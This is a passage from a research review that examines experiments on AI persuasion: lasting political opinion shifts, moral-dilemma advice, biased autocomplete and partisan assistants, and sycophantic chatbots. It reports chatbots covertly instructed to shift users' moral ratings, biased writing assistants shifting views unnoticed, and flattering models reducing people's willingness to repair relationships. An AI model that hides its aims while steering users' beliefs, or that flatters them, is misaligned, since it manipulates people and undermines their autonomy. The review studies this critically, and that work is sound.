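|---|---|---|---|
| People who know less | 14.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| People who know more, if knowledge protects against AI | 10.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| People who know more, if it makes humans more persuasive | 14.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the AI persuades informed people as easily as anyone else. They may only be better able to follow a human's brief argument. To learn whether knowledge protects people, researchers would have to compare the AI's effect with the control group separately for those who know more and those who know less. The quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues are more directly relevant to that question. In them, students resisted wrong answers more when they had been confident of the right one.

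The AI's lead was also larger among people who initially agreed less with the position (8.7 points) than among those who agreed more (3.7 points), perhaps because people who already agree have less room to raise their ratings. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

### Five to ten months later

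In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back. In the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 people rated their issues again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The experiment with the canvassers was more recent, so about five months had passed for its participants.

| | Immediately afterwards | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI (points) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
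| Effect of human persuaders (points) | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Most of the AI's effect had gone, but the rest was still distinguishable from zero, and the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had retained 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but these percentages are very uncertain. Even if the 12.9 points were exact, the AI could have retained anywhere from 3% to 26%. The humans could have retained anywhere from none to 26%. So the study shows only that the AI's effects did not fade noticeably faster, not that opinions people form in conversation with an AI last longer than those they form with a person.

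The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, which left them more freedom in how to analyse it. They limited that freedom by using the same statistical models as for the immediate results. People who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked with a human.

These results and those of the 2025 study come from different models and mostly different issues, so the figures of about 40% after one month and 14% after ten can't be reliably joined into a single curve. No study has yet measured the same political conversations at both times.

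A shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small for one person. It might still matter in a close vote if a campaign could reach millions of people, but the 14-minute conversations that produced it are hard to arrange outside a paid survey. Many people now talk to chatbots every week, though, and this follow-up can't show whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, when participants from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. Those who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence. The original gap was 14.7 pence, so at most about a third of it could have remained. But the charity kept the money that people had given right after the first conversation.

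## Experiments on moral judgments

In the political experiments, models changed opinions mostly by giving people information. Moral dilemmas leave less room for that because the dilemma states the facts. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. People can accept these facts and still disagree about what is right. If a conversation changes someone's judgment of such a case, the more likely cause is a change in how they weigh rules against outcomes, which is closer to a value than an opinion on housing policy is.

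### Advice about the trolley

The earliest of these experiments took place in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each and showed each participant a screenshot of one. Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, flipping a switch diverts the trolley away from five people and toward one. In the other, someone has to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. Most people normally approve of the switch and disapprove of the push.

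Participants' verdicts followed the advice in both versions of the dilemma. Whether a majority approved of the push even depended on which answer they had read. Whether the answer was attributed to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor" made little difference. When asked, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the verdicts that participants said they would have reached also varied with the advice, so they had not managed to discount it.

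The experiment had no live conversation, no rating before the advice and no follow-up. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could afterwards identify both their adviser and its advice. They had planned this exclusion beforehand, but people who remember advice have probably read it carefully, so the effect on everyone else may have been smaller.

There was also no group without advice, so the result doesn't show whether arguments for the sacrifice and arguments against it both worked. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added such a group in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% of the push. Advice written by GPT-4 changed verdicts on the switch but had no significant effect on the push, and Ikeda suggests that decisions based on negative emotion are harder to influence. The comparison is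 fairly weak because the 111 people without advice were not randomly assigned to that group but came from a separate survey a few weeks earlier.

Inconsistent advice pushes some users one way and some the other, so average opinion may not change. It could shift if models settle on one answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total good or harm an act does. A model could also pick up a moral leaning from its users and strengthen it by repeating it back to them as advice.

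### How twenty dilemmas become two scores

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested how a model that argues consistently affects people's moral judgments. They built two versions of GPT-4o. The rule-based model argued from deontology, the view that people must follow moral rules, such as not killing, even when breaking them would do more good. The outcome-based model argued from utilitarianism.

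The researchers could not measure the effect just by counting how often people accept harm, because someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five may either hold firmly to the rule against killing or care little about saving the five. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) separated these possibilities with process dissociation, a method first developed to study memory.

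The method uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) quotes an example from the original study. A young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. This dilemma is called incongruent because swerving breaks the rule against killing but saves more people. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old lady stood, so swerving both breaks the rule and leads to a worse outcome.

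The method assumes that a person's concern for outcomes decides a case with probability U. If it doesn't, the person's aversion to breaking the rule decides with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, both concerns lead to the answer "unacceptable". In an incongruent dilemma, only the rule does:

p(unacceptable | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

p(unacceptable | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

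Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives U, and dividing the lower one by (1 − U) gives D:

U = p(unacceptable | congruent) − p(unacceptable | incongruent)

D = p(unacceptable | incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. A man who rejects it in 60% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones has a U of 0.1 and a D of 0.56. Counting only the incongruent dilemmas would give them the same score, although she cares more than he does about both outcomes and the rule.

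D is undefined for someone who accepts every incongruent harm and rejects every congruent one, because U is then 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person from their first experiment and four from their second.

### A rule-based and an outcome-based model

In the first experiment, participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, ten of each type. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, for about two and a half exchanges on average, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. Of 160 people, 34 did not complete all three sessions, and 124 remained in the analysis.

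The table gives the average scores. They are evidently standardised, so that 0 is the average of all measurements and 1 is one standard deviation.

| Model | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

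Each model raised the score that matched its principle and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on D and 0.98 on U. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which understates the loss of about two-fifths of the difference on D.

They also conclude that the outcome-based model's influence is more stable, because D fell significantly (p = 0.017) and U did not (p = 0.116). But D fell by 0.23 and U by 0.16, which are not far apart, and the fact that only one fall was significant doesn't show that the two differ.

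This experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without a model. The scores that the models did not target hardly moved, which suggests that repetition alone had little effect. Dropout is a bigger concern, because about a fifth of the participants did not finish and the analysis left them out.

### What a higher score can mean

Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, doubt that the scores measure stable traits of individuals. They gave nine of the ten pairs of dilemmas to 1,010 people, repeatedly split the pairs into two halves, and compared each person's scores on the two halves. The reliability was 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 means perfect agreement. A large group's average can still be accurate when individual scores are this noisy, so this criticism does not undermine the differences that Lyu and colleagues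 found between groups.

A more serious problem for interpreting those differences is that people's answers to one dilemma barely predicted their answers to another. The median absolute correlation between dilemmas was 0.06. If most people applied one general standard to every case, those who accepted harm in one would tend to accept it in others. People may also read the cases differently from the researchers. In the dilemma about abortion, 74% accepted the act in both versions, perhaps because they saw no rule against it.

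The formulas also link the two scores. If a rule-based model persuaded the woman with a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83 to reject harm in 70% of the incongruent dilemmas instead of 50%, her U would fall by half, to 0.2, while her D would rise only to 0.88. To raise D without changing U, the model would have to increase her rejection of harm by the same number of percentage points in both kinds of dilemma. If she rejected harm in all the congruent dilemmas and 60% of the incongruent ones, her U would still be 0.4 and her D would be 1.

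So D can rise either because a person takes a moral rule more seriously or because she has become more willing to say no to whatever the dilemma proposes. Kunnari and colleagues mention a later refinement, the CNI model, which separately measures people's preference for acting or not acting. Lyu and colleagues used the older method, and the difference matters for their second experiment.

### From dilemmas to policies

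The second experiment had 274 American participants and added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with the controls, the rule-based model raised D by d = 0.77 and lowered U by 0.75. The outcome-based model raised U by 0.67 and had no clear effect on D. The rule-based model therefore changed both scores this time, which is unsurprising given how they are calculated.

Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, none of which the models had discussed. The policies included legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, mandatory organ donation after death, a near-total ban on private guns, and torture in the interrogation of terrorists. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

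Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based model raised D, which reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was 0.52 points, for agreement with abortion rights (interval 0.23 to 0.88). The outcome-based model raised U, but this had no significant effect on agreement with any policy or willingness to vote for it. The researchers had predicted this. People who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do, whereas people who are anxious to avoid taking part in a wrong may prefer to leave things as they are.

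These figures are indirect effects, which multiply two estimates. The rule-based model raised D by 0.63 compared with the control group, so an indirect effect of −0.52 implies that each additional point of D was associated with about 0.8 points less support for abortion rights. Random assignment justifies a causal reading of the 0.63 but not of the 0.8, because D scores were not randomly assigned within groups. Kunnari and colleagues note that religious people had higher D scores in the original research. Religious people may also oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to their trolley judgments, which could explain part of the 0.8. Differences in support between the three groups would be easier to trust, because they rest on random assignment alone.

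People may have turned against both torture and compulsory vaccination because they had come to believe in strict rules. But every policy was new, so they may instead have become more inclined to refuse things in general. Including proposals to abolish something would help to tell these explanations apart. Someone who opposes torture on principle should support a ban on it, but someone who has become wary of all change should not.

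### Everyday wrongs, judged more strictly or more leniently

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary situations instead of life-and-death dilemmas. The researchers recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight events, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants also rated how much punishment the person responsible deserved.

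After rating an event, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it discussed a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs. The participant then rated the event again.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot was told to lower it by bringing up things like motives, pressure and the chance to put matters right. If it was below 5, the chatbot was told to raise it by bringing up harm, duties and the people affected. If it was exactly 5, the direction was random. The instructions described the chatbot as neutral and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

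| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people who returned for the follow-up had rated any event low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their ratings rose by 1.25 points, while the shift towards leniency was about half a point.

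The abstract claims that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks and gives the largest d as 2.069, but the results section gives it as 2.269. Both figures seem too large for a change of 1.48 points, given how much the ratings varied. Dividing the change by the typical spread of the ratings at the two times compared gives a d of about 0.95 both right after the conversation and two weeks later. The paper's own tests found no significant difference between the ratings right after the conversation and those two weeks later, so the data don't show that the effect grew.

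Regression to the mean is a bigger worry here than in most of the other experiments, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. A rating of 8 that would have drifted to 7 anyway counts as successful persuasion. Such drift is hard to see in the table's control ratings, because they combine high and low first ratings, whose movements can cancel out.

Teng and colleagues therefore ran a supplementary check that compared the ratings the chatbot had tried to change only with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Right after the conversation, only the targeted ratings had moved, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, control ratings that began above 5 had fallen too. The persuaded ratings stayed where they were, which the researchers take as evidence that persuasion lasted independently of regression.

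If the control group's ratings fall towards the persuaded group's, some of the persuasive effect has gone. Suppose, with invented figures, that persuaded ratings go from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at follow-up, while matched control ratings go from 7.5 to 7.5 and then 7.1. The persuaded group's change from its first rating has grown from 0.5 to 0.7 points, but its difference from the controls, which is the persuasive effect, has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3. The supplementary check compares ratings right after the conversation with those at follow-up, but measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing the first ratings with the follow-up ratings in both matched groups.

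Punishment ratings changed little even when moral judgments did. Overall, the persuasive chatbot had a modest effect on punishment ratings right after the conversation, which disappeared within two weeks. The ratings did not change significantly at any point when the chatbot argued for leniency, and were significantly higher only at the follow-up when it argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues reply that they instructed the chatbot to target only immorality, and that punishment is a separate response that builds on earlier judgments. Both points are fair, but someone who had really come to see nepotism as less serious would probably also want to punish it less.

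Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That is possible, since the chatbot hid its aim, but the ratings don't establish it, because a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still find it pleasant and convincing. With 53 participants, the test could also miss a moderate difference. Asking people afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative. Krügel and colleagues asked their participants how they would have judged without advice, and the answers are better evidence that people underestimate the influence.

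The researchers chose eight events that people in a pilot study had rated as moderately immoral, so that opinions could move in either direction. One was a player passing the ball only to his friends. The pilot raters were not very confident in their judgments, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale. The paper's title refers to human moral values, but many people have only mild opinions about cases like these, and the result may not hold for the convictions they care about most.

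### A conversation about being wrong

The experiment in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* measured a general trait instead of responses to particular cases. Its 400 American participants answered six questions about how ready they are to accept that they may be wrong, such as whether they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence. Half then had a 12-minute conversation with GPT-4.1, which first explained what intellectual humility is, then helped them apply the idea to given situations, and finally asked them to invent or recall examples of their own. The others talked about pets, firefighters or health care.

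The average score rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the treated group and by 0.07 in the control group. The 0.19-point difference is about what a person would gain by raising one of the six answers by one point. An individual's gain counted as reliable if it exceeded 0.78 points, roughly what measurement error alone could produce. By that standard, 14.5% of the treated group improved, compared with 4.5% of the controls. The 346 people with complete data showed no detectable decay after 14 days, though that estimate is imprecise.

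These scores are normally very stable. In the control group, scores before and after the conversation correlated at 0.90. The researchers also cite a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy camp that failed to raise intellectual humility. It would be surprising if a 12-minute conversation succeeded where those failed, though it may have been better designed, because it made people practise the idea on examples from their own lives.

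But a demand effect could produce the same result. The model taught three parts of intellectual humility (knowing the limits of your knowledge, being open to opposing views and revising beliefs when the evidence is strong), and the six questions cover the same topics. After 12 minutes on these virtues, participants knew which answers described a humble person, while the controls had no such lesson. People may also have answered differently because the lesson changed how they understood the questions. The new answers lasted two weeks, which makes mere politeness a less likely explanation, but people can remember a lesson for that long without behaving any differently.

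The researchers defend the questionnaire by arguing that any single task would also measure other things. For example, a person who concedes a point in an argument may be humble, or may only dislike conflict. For future work, the researchers suggest a set of tasks that could show whether people who talked with the model revise their beliefs more when they see contrary evidence.

### Verdicts or values

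So far, the experiments show that a conversation can change people's verdicts on the cases they discussed, and that some of the change lasts two weeks. If the conversation had changed their values, their verdicts would also change on cases the model never mentioned, without new facts to explain the change.

Krügel and colleagues asked each person about a single dilemma. Teng and colleagues covered more cases, but many of their participants became stricter about one event and more lenient about another within the same hour. It is simpler to suppose that each conversation supplied considerations about one event, which participants took into account when judging it, than that they revised two values, such as loyalty and fairness, in opposite directions.

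Lyu and colleagues come closest to separating changes in people's principles from changes in their factual beliefs. Their models argued from one principle through 20 cases, and the dilemmas fixed most of the facts. But the researchers acknowledge that a participant may reject a harmful act because they doubt it would save anyone, and a model could raise or remove such doubts without affecting anybody's principles.

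The main difficulty is that the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas. A participant who remembered deciding that it was wrong to swerve could give that answer again without having adopted any general rule. Changing one's mind about each dilemma separately would produce the same scores as changing one general standard, and the tiny correlations that Kunnari and colleagues found suggest that many people judge these cases one at a time. The policy ratings covered subjects the models had not discussed, but they depend on the indirect effects and on the wording of proposals that would all introduce something new.

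A small change to the design would test much better whether the rule-based model supplied answers or changed a moral standard. Each participant could discuss five of the ten pairs of dilemmas and judge the other five without help, immediately and two weeks later, with a control group that talks to a model about something else. If the rule-based model changed people's judgments only on the pairs they had discussed, it would have supplied answers. If it changed their judgments on the undiscussed pairs by nearly as much, and their beliefs about what would happen in those dilemmas stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it had changed a standard.

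## Biased assistants, flattering chatbots and repeated use

In almost all experiments so far, researchers told a model to change someone's mind. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as help with an email or advice about a quarrel, and the model can influence them while it helps. Overseers, too, mostly use models for help, asking them to draft, summarise or check something. Experiments have shown that this influence happens, but few have measured how long it lasts.

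### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, as some email programs do. The researchers had set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, without telling the participants.

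People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, which is evidence against the explanation that paid participants accepted its text just to finish quickly. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). Simply having an assistant can't explain the result, because the two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions.

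Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Of those whose view it contradicted, 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those it agreed with.

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the task, because people asked beforehand might have felt bound by their answers. Random assignment should have made the groups' answers about the same, but using the assistant shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation. Apparently some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was, which would keep them from noticing the change.

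Participants took the survey in the same session as the writing, and the study had no later follow-up. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the team was still looking into how long the effects last.

In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study on more contested questions, such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wrote with a biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without one. That would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 9.4 in the British political study, where the models argued openly. The comparison is rough because the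 issues and scales differ, but the autocomplete tool's influence was evidently not trivial.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reported that the suggestions also shifted the attitudes of the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of them. In the first experiment, with 1,485 participants, the suggestions had a stronger effect than a fixed text.

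*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. Suppose a woman agrees both that social media spreads rumours and that it helps lonely people. If the assistant shows her only the first idea, she will probably write a critical essay. She may put the idea into her own words and add an example from her life, so that it feels like her own opinion. The researchers acknowledge that their work does not strictly establish causes, and that the effects may depend on using an assistant with strong opinions.

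### Warnings and labels

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested whether telling people about the bias would protect them. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman said the team had told people about the bias before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the participants who wrote with the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

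Telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased is close to the test for corruption proposed earlier. These participants did not go back to their old opinions. Some may have found an argument they still accepted on reflection. A person can know that an assistant is one-sided and still be convinced by an argument it suggested, such as that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Others may have wanted to correct for the bias but not known how, because they were not told which arguments the assistant had left out or how far their opinions had moved.

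By contrast, after the bunking conversations, a second AI rebutted the first one's specific claims, and this reversed people's new beliefs. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that giving people the missing facts helps more than warning them.

General labels also seem to do little. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment with messages about four policies, such as geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. Participants saw a message labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or without a label. The researchers planned for 1,500 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels on a 100-point scale, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

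Distrust can still reduce persuasion if it is strong enough, as it did in the earlier experiment that made a model seem politically biased. A one-line disclaimer may be too weak to make people that suspicious.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings failed to prevent or undo an immediate shift, but none of the reports on their study mentions a later follow-up, so the study is not evidence that the shift lasted. Teng and colleagues, whose chatbot also hid its purpose, found changed moral judgments after two weeks, but their chatbot argued with people about their ratings.

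### Partisan models and a city budget

In a commentary on the autocomplete study, The Transmitter objected that participants may not have understood the technology well enough. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence on this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each person a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. Participants did not know that the model might be biased. Each sent it at least three messages, and the average was five.

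In one task, participants learned about two obscure topics and rated their opinions before and after. The topics included covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, which conservatives usually support, and multifamily housing, which liberals usually support. Most people treated the model like a search engine, and 81% of first questions asked what the topic was. About 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

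The model's slant influenced them anyway. Democrats who discussed a conservative topic with the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of making a larger move in the conservative direction as Democrats who had talked with the neutral model (log-odds coefficient 0.98). Republicans who used the liberal model moved away from the conservative position (coefficient −0.79).

On the liberal topics, the conservative model reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model had itself moved both groups in the liberal direction, which left the liberal model little to add. Comparing the slanted models only with the supposedly neutral one would have hidden this shift, but the researchers also had ratings from before the conversation.

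In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They gave the model their plan, read its comments, discussed them and submitted a final version. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each service's share of the money when people used a model from the opposing side.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
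| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These changes are not adjusted for what people did after talking with the neutral model. When Fisher and colleagues compared them with the neutral group's changes, four of the eight were clearly different: education for both Democrats and Republicans, veterans' services for Democrats, and public safety for Republicans.

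The slanted and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but stressed different aspects of the budget. For instance, the conservative model focused more on security and the liberal one more on fairness. This fits the account in *Reactive Writers*, in which a model influences people through the ideas it selects.

About 54% of participants who had a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and it did not influence them significantly more or less than it influenced the others. This doesn't prove that noticing bias is useless, since the researchers point out that the sample may have been too small to show a difference. The people who notice bias may also be easier to move. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people noticed a slant more often when it opposed their own view, and they then had more room to move towards the model. Noticing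 could therefore have protected them somewhat without making them look less influenced than the rest.

Knowledge of AI seemed to reduce the effect a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less on the conservative topics, but the other results were weak. Participants rated their own knowledge, and only 32% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said they knew more than most people. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis for further work. They measured only immediate effects, so nobody knows whether the participants would have kept their new opinions.

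### Chatbots that agree with the user

According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot will probably give an affirming answer both to someone who asks whether movies are getting longer and to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. The paper attributes this sycophancy partly to training on human feedback.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human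 reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that there were no bins.

Two experiments tested the effects of such answers. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict for which Reddit readers had blamed the writer. They read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or did not, and answered questions as if they were the writer. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a flattering or a non-flattering model. The table shows the difference between the flattering and non-flattering versions on scales from 1 to 7.

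| | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's conflict, one reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Their own conflict, eight rounds | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more than the AI's reply told them and already had a view of who was to blame. Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, putting the matter right or changing their own behaviour. The study measured whether people intended to do these things, not whether they did.

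These differences do not show how much the flattery itself contributed. In the first experiment, the non-flattering reply agreed with Reddit's readers that the person was wrong, so it may have lowered people's confidence while the flattering reply raised it. A neutral model would make a better comparison, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used one in a preregistered test with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked with the flattering model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that flattery may do less harm compared with an impartial adviser than with a critical one.

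Even so, the two experiments give reason for concern about training, because people in both rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, has three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reports harm from even a single interaction. The study examined only brief interactions, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* noted. People answered the questions straight after reading the reply or finishing the chat, so the study doesn't show whether anyone was still less willing to apologise a few days later.

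Flattery also affects political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before being randomly assigned to groups. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People saw the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased.

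Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. The one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. If this is right, a developer who removed only the validation would make a chatbot less pleasant without much reducing its influence on opinions. The study's summary describes no follow-up, and the study had not yet been peer-reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

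### Three hundred judgments with the same AI

Small shifts could matter more if they accumulate over repeated use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot had participants repeatedly judge whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. People working alone chose "more sad" 52.2% of the time at first, but this small bias disappeared in later rounds (49.2%).

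The researchers then had people make 300 judgments alongside an AI with a stronger bias of this kind. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, but only 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The 0.3% is how often people change their minds unprompted, so almost all the changes were responses to the AI.

People may give way to a biased AI on one set of faces without judging the next set differently. In this study, people gave their first answer before seeing the AI's, so those answers can show whether its influence carried over. The paper reports that working with the biased AI made people more biased, even in these judgments made without its help. The loop in the title is completed when developers train the next AI on such judgments, as in the earlier argument about raters. The study compared judgments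 before and during the work with the AI, so it doesn't show whether people would still have been biased a week after they stopped using it.

### Four weekly conversations

*Talk2AI* covers a longer period and more natural conversations. In spring 2025 the researchers randomly assigned Italian adults to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large, and to one of three topics: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Each person talked with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, with ten turns per session. The researchers instructed the model to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, and the website prompted the person to challenge the model in return.

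After every session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity working on the topic.

The paper publishes its data for other researchers but does not report whether opinions changed more, less or in the same direction from one week to the next. The questions would make this hard to establish, because a person who reports a change of 30 in two successive weeks might have moved further in one direction or returned to where she started. One sample record shows a participant who was still fully convinced of the initial arguments, at 100, but rated the change in opinion at 50. People in several other experiments also judged their own changes poorly.

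The study had no control group and no measurement after the fourth session, so it can't show how much the conversations changed opinions or how long any change lasted. The final data included only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered (29%), and those who enjoyed arguing with a chatbot were presumably more likely to finish all four rounds. The dataset may still be useful for comparing models, because the researchers assigned the models at random.

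### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

Ibrahim and colleagues tracked changes over repeated sessions more directly. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or were in a control group that did not use one. The flattering model agreed with participants' views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one set out several perspectives. All three had the same instructions on tone and format.

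Participants felt more understood by both the flattering and neutral models as the weeks went on, and this feeling rose faster with the flattering one. The increases were small but occurred even though the models kept no record of earlier conversations. Participants' mood after each session and their certainty about their own perspective stayed flat or declined slightly. The flattering model left them no more certain than the neutral model did.

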